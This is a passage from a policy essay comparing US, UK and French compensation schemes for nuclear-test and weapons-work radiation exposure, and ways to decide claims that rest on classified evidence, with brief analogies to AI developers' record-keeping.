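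Finding the blood counts might not help many veterans win pensions. RAF medical staff at the time considered the counts "scientifically worthless" under service conditions, and a normal count doesn't rule out a smaller dose that could cause cancer years later. An abnormal count could still help a veteran raise a reasonable doubt.

On 25 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament he was setting up an independent panel under Bishop James Jones, who had led a similar inquiry into the Hillsborough stadium disaster, which killed 97 football supporters. In *PM statement on Nuclear Test Veterans*, Burnham (2026) called it a fact that the veterans had suffered cancers at well above the expected rate, which goes far beyond the 2016 tribunal's findings. The panel will oversee the release of documents, and its interim report is due by October 2027 (The Straits Times, *UK government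 launches probe into decades-long nuclear tests*, 2026). It won't decide pension claims, so the campaigners' call for a special tribunal remains unanswered.

### Is individual proof worth the trouble?

The main argument for individual proof is that it directs money to the people radiation most likely harmed. This matters to taxpayers, because paying $150,000 to each of the 39,557 workers whose dose reconstructions did not qualify them for payment would have cost about $5.9 billion, though some of them may since have qualified another way. The process also gives each family an account of what the worker was exposed to.

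But the calculation can look more exact than it is. A worker at 49% gets nothing and a worker at 50% gets the full payment, although the difference between them is far smaller than the uncertainty about either worker's dose.

The more serious objection is that individual proof can reward an agency for keeping poor records. If the claimant bears the burden of proof, each missing file weakens the claim. LABRATS's *Inside the MOD's Nuclear Test Records Disaster* accuses the British ministry of defeating pension claims by relying on gaps in the evidence that the ministry itself created. The American 99% rule is a partial answer, because missing data widens the range of possible doses and so raises the upper limit. The same principle would be appropriate for an AI developer that failed to log what its agents did, because the developer could otherwise protect itself by recording less.

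The rule doesn't help with an exposure that nobody knows about. NIOSH's worst case is the highest dose reasonably possible given the documented facts, and the Energy Department searches its own files for those facts. If a plant secretly handled a material that never appears in the records, and the workers never learned its name, NIOSH may leave it out of the worst case.

Workers with the poorest records can do worst. When NIOSH doesn't have enough information to estimate a dose, the formula can't be used and the Labor Department has to recommend refusing the claim. The worker's remaining hope is to qualify for the Special Exposure Cohort.

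## Paying by category instead of individual proof

The Special Exposure Cohort and RECA both pay people by category. Officials ask whether a person was in a listed place during a listed period and later developed a listed disease. If so, the law presumes that radiation from the weapons program was the cause, and nobody estimates a dose.

When legislators adopt a presumption, they accept that the government will pay some people who would have become ill anyway, so that it doesn't refuse people whom radiation did harm. A presumption also makes secrecy less of an obstacle, because most people can show where they lived and what illness they have without a government file.

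### RECA's tests for its four groups

The U.S. Congress designed RECA as a "non-adversarial alternative to litigation". In July 2025 it widened the areas and periods RECA covers. It also added a fourth group, people who lived near waste from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The table summarizes the rules, which the Congressional Research Service sets out in full.

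| Group | Place or work | Time | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | Utah, Idaho, New Mexico, six Arizona counties, five Nevada counties and part of a sixth | One year between 21 January 1951 and 6 November 1962 (from 24 September 1944 in New Mexico), or all of 30 June to 31 July 1962 | 19 types of cancer |
| Test participants | A listed job at a US atmospheric test, or in cleaning equipment or monitoring fallout | A test period before 1963, or the six months after it | The same 19 |
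| Uranium workers | Mining, milling, core drilling, ore transport or cleanup in 11 states | One year between 1942 and 1990, though miners can show a set level of exposure instead | Lung and kidney cancer, and several chronic lung and kidney diseases |
| People near waste | 40 zip codes in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska | Two years since 1 January 1949 | The 19, plus bone and kidney cancer |

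The disease lists still partly account for cause. Leukemia must appear at least two years after a downwinder's first exposure, and the other cancers at least five years after, because radiation takes time to cause cancer. Liver cancer doesn't count if the patient has cirrhosis or hepatitis B, which are common causes of it.

The periods are much looser. The government conducted no atmospheric nuclear tests in Nevada between the end of October 1958 and July 1962, but someone who lived in Utah only from 1959 to 1961 still qualifies. The period for people who lived near waste has no end date, so a person who moved to a listed part of the St. Louis area in 2015 could qualify.

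People near radioactive waste can claim for leukemia only if they were first exposed after the age of 20. This restriction is hard to justify, since Judge Jenkins, in the downwinders' lawsuit, treated children as especially sensitive to radiation.

### One downwinder's claim

A hypothetical woman was born in Salt Lake City in 1950, moved to Oregon in 1956 and was diagnosed with breast cancer in 1998. Before the 2025 amendments, her claim would have failed because RECA covered only the southern part of Utah. She now meets all three conditions: she lived in a listed state, stayed there for more than a year after January 1951, and developed a listed cancer more than five years after her first exposure.

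She sends the Justice Department a claim form with proof of residence, medical records and identification. If she shows that her family lived in Salt Lake City, a regulation lets officials presume that she was there throughout. They don't ask which way the wind blew, how much milk she drank or whether her mother had breast cancer. If they approve the claim, she receives $100,000. If they refuse it, she has 60 days to appeal within the department and can then go to federal court.

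She would probably have lost her claim under an individual assessment. Breast cancer is common, and fallout would have had to double her risk to bring the probability of causation to 50%.

The hardest part of her claim may be proving where she lived as a small child seventy years ago. A bill introduced in 2026 would let claimants use sworn affidavits (Office of Rep. Moylan, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026*, 2026).

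### How many RECA claims succeed

The Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 02/25/2026* (2026) shows that officials approved 27,310 of the downwinder claims filed before July 2025 and refused 5,310, an approval rate of 83.7%. It also shows lower rates for the other groups, at 73.9% for uranium millers, 71.2% for ore transporters, 62.4% for miners and 59.0% for test participants. By comparison, 26% of NIOSH's dose reconstructions had reached the 50% mark by July 2026.

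The department's figures don't include reasons for the refusals. One plausible explanation for the gap is that downwinders can rely on family papers and public records, while test participants need evidence of what they did at a military site, and the government holds most of that evidence. If so, a presumption works best when claimants can prove every condition themselves.

It is too early to know how often claims under the 2025 rules will succeed. The Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 04/27/2026* (2026) shows that officials had approved 1,539 new downwinder claims and refused none by 27 April 2026. But another 9,818 were still pending, and officials may have decided the easiest claims first.

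### When missing records help the worker

Only Congress can add a category to RECA. Nuclear weapons workers can ask officials to add one to the Special Exposure Cohort.

Congress chose the first members. Some had worked for at least 250 days before February 1992 at any of three uranium enrichment plants, and had worn radiation badges or done work similar to that of people who wore them. Others had been exposed to radiation from three underground tests on Amchitka Island in Alaska. Officials have since added other classes, which the Department of Labor lists. One covers everyone who worked for at least 250 days at Bethlehem Steel's plant in Lackawanna, New York, between 1949 and 1952. Members with any of 22 listed cancers qualify without a dose reconstruction.

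A new class has to meet two conditions, as Szymendera explains. It must be infeasible to estimate the group's radiation doses with sufficient accuracy, and there must be a reasonable likelihood that the radiation endangered the members' health. Workers, their survivors and labor unions can all petition. The decision then goes through four stages:

1. NIOSH, the agency that estimates doses, checks whether the petition qualifies for evaluation. If it does, NIOSH has 180 days to evaluate it and make a recommendation.
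2. The Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health, whose members the president appoints, investigates the petition, holds public meetings and makes its own recommendation.
3. If the board recommends adding the class, the Secretary of Health and Human Services has 30 days to act. If the secretary does nothing, the class is added automatically.
4. Congress has another 30 days to change the decision.

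Missing evidence usually hurts a claimant, but under the first condition it can help. Suppose two machinists at different plants did the same job and developed colon cancer. The first plant kept good records, so NIOSH estimates the machinist's dose and calculates a 30% probability that it caused the cancer, and the claim fails. The second plant kept almost no records, so NIOSH can't estimate anyone's dose there. The workers petition successfully, and the second machinist receives $150,000.

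This is unfair to the first machinist. But refusing both would let the government benefit from its own and its contractors' failure to keep records. The petition also lets a union or a single well-informed volunteer prove the gap in the records once for everybody, so that each worker doesn't have to.

If the second machinist had prostate cancer, which isn't on the list, he would still need a dose estimate, even though the class was created because NIOSH couldn't make an accurate one.

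Officials often disagree about whether the records are good enough. The Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health's *165th Meeting* (2026) describes a dispute over construction subcontractors at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear weapons plant in South Carolina. The cohort already included those who worked there between 1972 and 1990. Their employers had usually tested them for radioactive material in the body after particular jobs, not on a regular schedule. In 1992 a new contractor introduced a formal procedure for these tests, but a working group of the board concluded that it took time to be fully adopted, and wanted to extend the cohort to cover work through the end of 1993.

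NIOSH disagreed, saying that it had a very large amount of test data from the site, that tested subcontractors had results like those of other workers, and that average doses were well below 100 millirem. That is less than a third of what the average American receives from natural sources in a year. The board members debated the missing tests, whether such doses could have endangered anyone, and how long the petitioners had already waited. They voted nine to three to add the class, and by August it was part of the cohort (Nelson 2026, *Special Exposure Cohort Overview*).

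The vote is easier to defend on the first condition than on the second. A few workers could have received doses much larger than the average, and the missing tests might have been theirs. But if gaps in the records are enough to show that workers were in danger, the second condition adds very little to the first.

By 29 April 2026, NIOSH had received 268 petitions and officials had added 132 classes (Hughes 2026, *Special Exposure Cohort Overview*). Another 113 petitions had failed to qualify for evaluation, and 37 had qualified without producing a class. These figures don't give a simple success rate because the last three add up to more than 268, even without the ten petitions the board was still reviewing.

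The cohort has become the main way that weapons workers with cancer get paid. Szymendera reported in 2022 that it accounted for about 70% of the cancer cases paid under Part B of the act, which provides the $150,000 payments. More recent Labor Department figures, such as those in *Department of Labor's Presentation* (Hanauer, August 2026), don't separate the cohort from dose reconstruction. Marion-Moss reported that by the end of July, officials had withdrawn 3,739 claims from NIOSH because the workers could use the cohort instead.

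Avoiding dose reconstruction saves time and money. In 2010 GAO found that dose reconstruction was the main reason some claims took longer than others. Running Part B cost $106 million in 2008, and administration had averaged about 20% of the program's total cost.

Secrecy can still hinder a petition, because petitioners need to know enough about a plant to show that its records are inadequate. Denise DeGarmo represents petitioners from the Pinellas Plant, a former weapons factory in Florida. In material published by EECAP, a group that assists claimants, she said she had worked from public archives and documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, and "categorically" denied having received classified information. A volunteer who relies on public sources can't tell whether a secret file fills a gap she finds in them.

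The cohort's first condition could be useful for AI. If a developer can't reconstruct what its agents did during a certain period, a program could presume that they harmed every organization whose systems they entered. The developer would have a reason to keep better records if it had to pay the claims itself. In the weapons program, the Treasury pays the workers, so a contractor that kept poor records loses nothing when officials add a class of workers to the cohort.

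### Presumptions that officials can rebut

A presumption is weaker if officials can set it aside in individual cases. Under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA), the Justice Department can't deny a downwinder's claim by showing that her radiation dose was tiny. Programs for American veterans and for victims of French nuclear tests give officials more room to dispute individual claims.

Congress passed the Radiation-Exposed Veterans Compensation Act in 1988, two years before RECA. The Act covers veterans who took part in nuclear tests, served in the occupation of Hiroshima or Nagasaki, or were prisoners of war in Japan. It also covers veterans whose service would have qualified them for the Special Exposure Cohort. If they develop a listed illness, the VA presumes that their service caused it and pays disability compensation. The VA can rebut this presumption only with positive evidence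 of another cause.

The PACT Act of 2022 applied this method to burn pits, the open fires where the military burned waste in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. Veterans who served in a listed country after a listed date don't have to show that they breathed the smoke. The act also extended the radiation presumption to troops who had cleaned up the nuclear test site at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific, or the sites in Spain and Greenland where bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed. A rule based on location is simple for most veterans, but it doesn't help someone who can't prove where he served because the mission was secret.

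France tested nuclear weapons in the Algerian Sahara and French Polynesia between 1960 and 1996. Its law of 5 January 2010 looked much like RECA, with listed places, periods and diseases. But it let officials refuse a claim if the risk from the tests was "negligible" in that person's case. Officials therefore still had to estimate individual doses and probabilities, and most early claims failed.

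The French parliament removed the exception in February 2017. Less than two years later, in the budget law for 2019, it again let officials rebut the presumption, this time by showing that the person had received less than 1 millisievert (100 millirem) in a year, the usual legal limit for exposing the public. This threshold is clearer than "negligible", and officials bear the burden of proof, but the result again depends on measurements and models that the state controls. In a program for secret harms, an exception like this could bring back most of the problems the presumption was meant to solve.

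### What a presumption costs

Suppose 10,000 people lived in a fallout area and later developed a listed cancer, and the fallout had raised everyone's risk of these cancers by 5%. For every 100 cancers that would have happened anyway, the fallout caused five more. It therefore caused 5 out of every 105 cases, or about 476 of the 10,000.

If the government requires a probability of at least 50%, it pays nobody, because everyone's probability is 4.8%. This saves money but leaves all 476 people without compensation.

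With a presumption, it pays all 10,000 people. At $100,000 each, this costs $1 billion, or about $2.1 million for each cancer that the fallout caused. Everyone harmed by the fallout is paid, but more than 95% of the money goes to people whose cancer had another cause.

A third option is to pay in proportion to the probability. Each person gets about 4.8% of $100,000, or $4,760. The total is $47.6 million, the same as paying $100,000 to each of the 476 people if anyone could identify them.

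These results depend heavily on how much the exposure raised the risk:

| Increase in risk | Cancers caused, out of 10,000 | A 50% test pays | Cost of a presumption per cancer caused | Proportional payment to each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 476 | Nobody | $2.1 million | $4,760 |
| 50% | 3,333 | Nobody | $300,000 | $33,300 |
| 100% | 5,000 | Everybody | $200,000 | $50,000 |

The 50% test pays nobody until the risk doubles, then pays everybody. The 99% rule softens this for weapons workers whose doses are uncertain. The table assumes everyone received the same dose. It may also undercount the harm, since radiation might have made some people ill years earlier than they otherwise would have been.

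Proportional payment has some scientific support. *Ethical thinking in occupational and environmental medicine* recounts that in 1984 a National Academy of Sciences committee objected to the term "probability of causation". The committee preferred "assigned share", because the number describes a group and officials assign it to each member only to pay compensation. If we know only the group's share, it makes sense to pay each member that share of full compensation.

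But a check for $4,760 could seem insulting to someone dying of cancer, particularly if the government had lied about the danger. The government also has to agree on the number with people who have little reason to trust it. If the exposure data is secret, an outside reviewer would have to check the calculation and publish only the result. Under a presumption, nobody has to estimate how much the risk rose, so there is no calculation to agree on or check.

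A presumption is therefore easiest to justify when the increase in risk was large, or when the government's own secrecy or poor records prevent anyone from measuring it. If the increase was small and well measured, paying everyone the full amount needs a justification other than causation, such as that people were put at risk without being told. RECA's apology and its "compassionate payments" fit that reasoning.

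Programs can also combine these approaches. Facebook's settlement with its content moderators paid everyone a minimum amount and paid more to those with a diagnosis. A program for data labelers could likewise make a small payment to everyone who did the work and a larger one to those with a listed illness. Categories would be much harder to design for victims of a new kind of AI-assisted attack, because nobody would know in advance where the victims lived or what illness they would have.

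### Where to draw the boundary

The cost of a presumption depends on who it covers. Each time legislators extend the covered area to places with less fallout, they add people whose cancers are less likely to have come from the tests. But the boundary also has to follow the real pattern of fallout closely enough for the people it excludes to accept it.

RECA's first boundaries covered parts of Utah, Nevada and Arizona. In 2005 a National Academies committee criticized the use of such boundaries, because fallout had spread across much of the country and some people outside the listed counties had probably received higher doses than some people inside them. It recommended that Congress open the program to people anywhere in the United States and decide claims by the probability of causation. It expected few of these people to qualify, because it thought fallout was unlikely to have been a substantial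 cause of most people's cancers.

The committee was right that fallout doesn't follow county lines, but its solution would have been worse for most downwinders than the rule it criticized. Their doses depended on details such as where their milk came from in the 1950s, which few people can document now, and the government had not measured most residents' exposure. It would have been better to keep the presumption and revise the list of eligible counties using estimates of the dose in each county.

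Congress instead expanded the categories in 2025. The amendments made New Mexico's downwinders eligible, eighty years after the Trinity test, and added all of Idaho and the rest of Utah. Covering whole states makes claims simpler but creates new anomalies. A person who lived in Wendover, Utah, in the 1950s can claim, but a neighbor across the state line in Elko County, Nevada, cannot.

Las Vegas is also outside the boundary, though it is much closer to the test site than any part of Idaho. Its exclusion makes some sense because the testers preferred to explode bombs when the wind was blowing away from the city. Distance is a poor guide to dose, which is another reason to base the map on fallout estimates.

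The Office of Rep. Moylan, who represents Guam in Congress, lists other places that are still left out. His bill would add Guam, Colorado, Montana and the rest of Nevada and Arizona. It would also let people petition for new classes, which the president could approve, somewhat like the Special Exposure Cohort. People from places the bill doesn't name could then present evidence of fallout to officials without first persuading Congress to change the law.

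## Proving a claim when the records are secret

With a presumption, claimants don't have to prove what made them ill, but they still have to prove they were in the listed place. Downwinders can often do this with family papers. Someone who worked at a secret site may have only a data-masked service record, which hides where they served.

### The guards at Tonopah

In 1983 the Air Force sent Dave Crete, a newly trained security guard, to the Nevada Test and Training Range, which contains the old nuclear test site. He spent his weekdays there for almost four years, patrolling on foot around the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft. His patrols were a few miles from land that officials considered too contaminated to enter. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bill Would Aid Vets Exposed to Radiation, Toxins at Nevada Range*, Crete says the guards wore ordinary fatigues and no radiation badges.

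The F-117 has been public knowledge since the 1980s, and Crete can tell reporters which squadron he belonged to. But the VA wants military documents showing that a veteran served on the range, and Crete says those documents are still classified, as Air Force Times reported in May 2026. Susie Lee, a Nevada congresswoman, said at a hearing that month that the VA had refused him benefits because the Defense Department would not hand over his records. *Lee Implores Hegseth to Help NV Veterans Exposed to Radiation and Toxins* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Susie Lee, includes a transcript.

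Lifting the secrecy would help veterans whose records are masked, but not any whose records no longer exist. Lee said the documents exist and the department only has to release them, but her colleague Dina Titus told a meeting of veterans that some records from the nuclear tests were incomplete, lost or destroyed, Stars and Stripes reported.

Civilians who worked on the same land for the Energy Department can claim compensation more easily. The department recognizes parts of the range as contaminated, including the Tonopah Test Range, where Crete served. Its workers can claim under EEOICPA, which pays $150,000 for a radiation-induced cancer and up to $250,000 more for illnesses caused by toxic substances. The Defense Department doesn't classify the range as a place where toxic exposure happened, so its own personnel have no special program, even if they worked beside the Energy Department's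 workers.

Compensation for the civilians isn't automatic, although the veterans' supporters sometimes describe it that way. A civilian needs a qualifying illness, and usually either a dose estimate or membership in the Special Exposure Cohort. The civilians' larger advantage is that the Energy Department has to verify their employment and supply their records, even when those records are secret. The Defense Department has no equally clear duty to the guards.

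### What is known about their health

The contamination is well documented. A 1975 federal report, which the magazine quotes, described tests at Tonopah with plutonium, depleted uranium and beryllium, and the burning of explosive waste in open pits. In 1963 American and British scientists scattered plutonium there to study how it spreads, in some cases just east of the runway. The 1975 report found no indication that the plutonium had moved past the fences, but in 1993 an Energy Department survey found substantial americium contamination several miles beyond the fences. Americium forms as plutonium decays, and it can stay in the body for decades and cause cancer.

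None of this establishes how much any guard breathed in, or that the guards became ill more often than other people their age. Those claims come from the veterans themselves. Crete has had chronic bronchitis and lipomas, noncancerous lumps of fatty tissue. When he met eight old friends from the range in 2014, six said they had tumors. He has since talked to about 1,000 people with similar worries, but people who are ill are more likely to contact him. The VA can't check whether the rate is unusual because it doesn't track illnesses by where veterans served.

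Crete's group, The Invisible Enemy, also keeps a list of range workers who have died. Lee said it had grown from 462 names to 565 in thirteen months, an average of one every two days, but her figures work out to about one every four days. The list doesn't show what killed these people, and some may have died years before anyone added their names.

The case for helping the guards therefore rests on their unmeasured exposure to a known hazard, not on a proven excess of disease. Congress paid weapons workers on that basis when their doses couldn't be estimated, which is a good reason to treat the guards the same way.

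### What Congress has done so far

Two sets of bills would help in different ways. The PROTECT Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 1400*, 2025) would presume that anyone on duty at the range between 1972 and the end of 2004 was exposed. It would also add lipomas and "tumor related conditions" to the illnesses the VA presumes came from service. But it gives a veteran with a masked record no way to prove he was there.

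Nevada's senators, Jacky Rosen and Catherine Cortez Masto, proposed the *FORGOTTEN Veterans Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. It would have required the Air Force to identify everyone stationed on the Nevada Test and Training Range since the first nuclear test in Nevada in January 1951, without asking them for evidence. If the location was classified, the service record could contain just a checked box indicating that the person had served somewhere with potential toxic exposure.

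The Senate put much of this into its defense bill for 2026. In December 2025 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had it taken out of the bill, which authorized about $900 billion for a single year. Rosen's office said the reason was the cost, $115 million over ten years, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Rosen blasts deletions from defense bill leaving test site veterans behind* (2025).

Two smaller measures survived. The Defense Department must report to Congress by January 2027 on how it will identify veterans of contaminated and classified sites and help them document their service. The law also requires the department to keep a central record of each service member's exposures and share it with VA benefits staff. Under the U.S. Code's *Individual Longitudinal Exposure Record*, officials must explain to Congress every year how they intend to include classified exposures, but the law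 doesn't set a date for including them.

Veterans can't see their own entries, according to the Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's *In Committee, Rosen Helps Advance Bipartisan National Defense Bill with Major Wins*, so a guard can't tell whether his time at Tonopah is missing. In June 2026 Lee proposed letting veterans view the parts they are authorized to see, and request corrections.

A Senate committee rewrote the FORGOTTEN bill and approved it in March 2026. The new text would bar the VA from demanding proof of exposure to a specific substance "if service at a covered location is established". Service at the location is the hardest fact to establish, and it would still be required, although the VA would have to search the military's records for it. In June the senators introduced another version with Lee and a Republican colleague. Named after Crete, it would require the Defense Department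 to give the VA documentation of each veteran's service, according to *Cortez Masto Joins Nevada Delegation on Bipartisan Bill to Support Veterans* (Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, 2026).

Lee also tried to attach the committee's terms to the 2027 defense bill. The House passed its version in July 2026 while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Rosen's list of what she won in the Senate committee's version includes a broader exposure record but no benefits for range veterans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised Lee in May to look into the matter and reply.

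Lee's amendment and the committee's text would both extend the VA's radiation presumption to service anywhere on the range. But the committee's text limits its other help, including the ban on demanding proof of a specific exposure, to the parts that are masked or classified and the Energy Department's listed sites. Lee's amendment usefully extends that help to the whole range, which is simpler for veterans and protects the secret better. Applying the committee's ban to a veteran would suggest that he worked at a secret site, because it mainly covers those, while applying Lee's would show only that he was somewhere in an area of nearly three million acres.

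### How the weapons workers' program handles secrets

Claims under EEOICPA have involved secret evidence since the program began. According to the Department of Energy's *Security Plan for the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program* (2009), an adversary could learn a great deal about American nuclear weapons from the program's reports alone. The plan divides the work so that people with clearances can use the secrets and everyone else gets a safe version.

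Some staff at the Labor Department and NIOSH, and some members of the program's advisory board, hold the Energy Department's "Q" clearance, which covers nuclear weapons secrets. Getting a clearance can take up to a year. NIOSH uses public information where it can. According to its *Handling Sensitive Data*, it turns to classified sources when the public ones are missing, incomplete, implausible or plainly wrong.

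A worker may need to describe something secret to explain how he was exposed. He can travel to an Energy Department site and talk to NIOSH on a secure phone line, according to Cold War Patriots' *NIOSH explains dose reconstruction process* (2022). For secret interviews in person, the security plan requires a secure room and an interviewer with a Q clearance, and forbids recording. If the worker is too old or ill to travel, a senior official can allow the interview somewhere less secure. An interviewer without a clearance can hold ordinary conversations but must first warn the worker which subjects to avoid.

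The interviewer's notes then go through a review:

1. At a working weapons site, the local classification office reads the notes before they leave. For closed sites, the staff send them to the Energy Department's headquarters.
2. Officials remove anything secret and suggest replacement wording that makes the same point safely.
3. They review each draft report, and review it again if the authors change technical details such as quantities, locations or materials.
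4. Headquarters, or an office it chooses, checks the final report before anyone publishes it.

Replacement wording is the most useful part of this procedure. Only blacking out sentences can leave a report that makes no sense, but having to rewrite them makes the reviewer think about what the reader needs. For example, "He machined a metal that gives off alpha radiation" might be enough to estimate a dose without naming the part or the weapon.

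The weakness is that the Energy Department reviews reports about its own plants. It has no role in deciding claims, which helps, but it decides what the public reports can contain. The plan calls for "timely" reviews but sets no deadline, and questions about handling documents go back to an Energy Department manager. An outside reviewer with a clearance could compare a sample of the original notes with the published versions.

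### The K-25 exposure data

Using secret data to decide a claim is easier than using it in science. In the mid-1990s NIOSH was planning a study of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, among workers at K-25, a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee. When it asked the plant what the workers had been exposed to, staff replied that some of the chemical and radiation data was classified, including data on known or suspected risk factors for the disease.

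NIOSH had a policy against using classified information in its health research, because other scientists couldn't check the results. Larry Elliott, who led its exposure assessment section, wrote to the Energy Department asking it to declassify all the data on worker exposure. If the department couldn't, he wanted a code that would hide the identity of secret compounds and processes. A panel was due to consider the request.

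With such a code, researchers could study whether workers exposed to "compound A" developed myeloma more often than their colleagues, and publish the result. They could not compare that result with studies of the same compound elsewhere, and a doctor could not use it to choose a test. A clever reader might also identify the compound from the amounts and the building. Even so, workers could have learned from a coded study whether their jobs had put them at risk.

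In 2000, Congress put workers from K-25 and two other enrichment plants in the Special Exposure Cohort, whose list of cancers includes multiple myeloma. A K-25 worker with that cancer who meets the other conditions can therefore be paid without anyone revealing what compound A was.

### Brain injuries with a disputed cause

The HAVANA Act of 2021 deals with a harm whose cause is secret and disputed. Starting in 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers in Havana, and later elsewhere, reported sudden sounds or pressure in the head, followed by dizziness, headaches and trouble concentrating. Some of them believe a foreign government attacked them with an energy weapon. In 2023 most US intelligence agencies judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible. In January 2025 two of the seven agencies involved judged a foreign weapon more plausible than they had before.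 Much of the evidence is classified, so the victims can't examine it.

The act lets the CIA, the State Department and other agencies pay their people for qualifying brain injuries without resolving that dispute. The State Department's 2022 rules require a board-certified specialist, such as a neurologist, to certify the injury. One way to qualify is to have new, disabling neurological symptoms that needed at least a year of treatment and are supported by a scan, an examination or another test. The doctor doesn't have to identify a weapon or an attacker. The department then decides whether the person and the incident are covered.

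The usual payment, $140,475 in 2022, is 75% of a year's pay at a senior government grade. It rises to 100%, or $187,300 in 2022, if, for example, the person can't go back to work or needs a full-time caregiver. GAO reported in 2024 that 334 people had qualified for treatment in the military health system, which indicates the scale but isn't a count of payments.

The main complaint is that agencies decide claims inconsistently. Each agency writes its own rules and judges its own people's claims, so a diplomat and an intelligence officer with the same symptoms can get different decisions. In December 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that some CIA personnel had struggled to get care and benefits. A single office deciding claims for every agency would be fairer, although its staff would need clearances to handle claims from people who work undercover.

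Claimants under the act don't have to prove the secret fact, so their claims depend on the medical evidence. Studies by the National Institutes of Health, published in 2024, found no consistent signs of brain injury on the patients' scans. The State Department's rules accept other kinds of findings, so people whose scans look normal may still qualify.

### Five tools for secret evidence

The HAVANA Act's approach won't work when a claim depends on a secret fact, such as where a guard was stationed. Somebody has to confirm that fact or decide the claim without it. The table compares five ways to do this. A cleared examiner is a claims official who may see secret evidence that the claimant isn't allowed to see.

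| Tool | What it reveals | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of covered service that names no place | That the person served at one of a group of hazardous places | The agency leaves people off, and outsiders can't check |
| Cleared examiner | Only the decision | The examiner sides with the agency for reasons the claimant never sees |
| Cleared representative | The secret file, to one person on the claimant's side | The agency delays or refuses the clearance |
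| Unclassified summary | Selected facts in safe wording | The writer omits facts that would help the claimant |
| Rule that unexplained withholding counts against the agency | Perhaps that the agency has something to hide | A claimant invents service at a place the agency won't discuss |

A certificate would be the simplest solution to Crete's problem, because he already knows where he was and only lacks official confirmation. It has to cover enough places that it doesn't reveal which one he was at, since a certificate issued by only one secret base would identify that base.

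The certificate may also give a doctor too little information. In June 2026 Lee proposed a check box for service at masked or classified places, followed by medical screening for the specific exposure (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). But a doctor who sees only a checked box can't tell whether to look for beryllium disease or radiation damage. The proposal also covers only people still on active duty, and the military would have until 2029 to add the box. A certificate could name the type of hazard instead of the place, unless naming the hazard would also reveal something secret, as the Air Force argued about the chemicals at Groom Lake.

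A certificate would suit workers who test whether AI models can help design weapons. It could give the dates and the general type of material, which is probably all a therapist or claims official needs, without describing what the model produced.

An examiner with a security clearance can settle the facts that a certificate leaves out. The VA already has a process like this for special forces, and extending it to guards and mechanics wouldn't require publishing anything. But the claimant has to trust an examiner who may work for the agency that pays. A program could have a second examiner, from a different agency, decide a sample of the claims again without seeing the first decision. It could also publish approval rates for secret and ordinary claims. A large gap would be a reason to investigate, though not proof of bias.

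**A cleared representative** can notice what an examiner has no reason to look for. For example, a guard's lawyer might see in a patrol log that the guard's route crossed a contaminated area. But the lawyer may be unable to ask the guard about it after reading the log, a familiar problem for British special advocates, so it helps to interview the client thoroughly before opening the file. Since a clearance can take a year, a program should have a group of cleared lawyers ready before anyone files a claim, and the agency defending the claim shouldn't control who joins the group.

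**An unclassified summary** is the only one of the five that gives the claimant something to respond to. In American criminal courts, a judge can accept a summary in place of secret evidence only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defense. A claims program could adopt the same test and have the examiner apply it rather than the agency that wrote the summary. A line such as "records do not support the claimed exposure" would fail, because the claimant couldn't tell whether the records showed he was elsewhere or didn't exist.

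**A rule against unexplained withholding** is for agencies that won't cooperate with any of this. If the Defense Department neither confirmed nor denied that a man had served at Tonopah, the VA would have to accept that he had. To deter invented claims, he should first have to produce some evidence, such as statements from two people he served with. The department could still defeat a false claim by showing the real record to a cleared examiner in secret.

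Whether the rule changes an agency's behavior depends on who pays. The Defense Department holds the guards' records, but the VA pays their benefits from its own budget, so the Defense Department would lose no money if a claim succeeded because it didn't answer. Congress could fix this by charging the department for each such claim.

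## Setting the payment, its conditions and its funding

Officials who accept a claim must then decide how much to pay, and someone must fund the payment. RECA and Part B of EEOICPA, the weapons workers' program, each pay nearly everyone in a group the same sum. Part E, which covers contractors' employees made ill by any toxic substance, pays according to how badly the illness has affected them. The table draws on reports by the Congressional Research Service and Szymendera.

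| Program | Living claimant | Medical care | Survivors, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECA: downwinders, test participants, uranium workers | $100,000 | None from RECA | $100,000 |
| RECA: people near waste | At least $50,000, depending on unreimbursed medical bills | None beyond that | $25,000 |
| EEOICPA Part B | $150,000 | All care for the covered illness | $150,000 |
| EEOICPA Part E | Up to $250,000 | All care for the covered illness | $125,000 to $175,000 |

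The programs differ most in medical care. By August 2026 EEOICPA had paid $16.5 billion in compensation and almost as much in medical bills, Hanauer reported. It covers a weapons worker's colon cancer treatment with no deductible or copayment, as well as travel to appointments, while a downwinder with the same cancer gets compensation but no medical coverage. The National Academies committee that criticized RECA's boundaries in 2005 also wanted the government to cover screening and treatment, but RECA still covers neither.

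Payments can be scaled to the loss, as they are under Part E. It pays $2,500 for each percentage point of lasting impairment, $10,000 for each year before retirement age in which the worker's wages were down by a quarter to a half, and $15,000 for each such year in which they were down by more than half. A machinist with a 30% impairment who lost 60% of his wages for six years would get $75,000 plus $90,000, or $165,000. If his illness is a cancer that also qualifies under Part B, he would get another $150,000.

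A flat sum is quicker and spares the claimant an inquiry into their finances. But assessing a payment based on the claimant's losses need not involve the secret, since the evidence comes from wage records and a doctor's examination. A program for secret harms could pay a flat sum as soon as it accepts the claim and assess the rest later.

### Offsets, survivors and inflation

An offset reduces one payment because the person has already received another for the same harm. RECA deducts VA disability pay and any money from lawsuits over the same exposure. A downwinder who had settled a suit over her cancer for $30,000 would get $70,000 instead of $100,000. The VA also reduces a veteran's benefits if RECA paid first. Uranium workers are an exception, because EEOICPA adds $50,000 and medical care to their $100,000 from RECA.

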